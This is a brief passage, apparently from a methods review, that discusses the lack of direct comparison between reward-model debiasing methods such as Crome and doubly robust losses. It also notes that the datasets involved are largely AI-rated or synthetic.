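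Srivastava, Wang, Shinoda, Ng, Hwang and their colleagues did not test their methods against a doubly robust one. The ImplicitRM experiments included doubly robust losses, but they used simulated copying of single answers rather than pairwise choices. Any ranking of these methods against a doubly robust one therefore rests on the methods' assumptions, not on experimental results.

Existing experiments also can't settle the matter, because most of their data didn't come from human raters. Crome's training data came from UltraFeedback, which an AI rated. About 71% of the pairs used for patterning came from Magpie, a family of synthetic datasets. These data have little rater confounding to correct, so a fair comparison needs human labels with recorded rater traits. It could also test the two methods together, using doubly robust labels for the human comparisons and adding Crome's rewrites.
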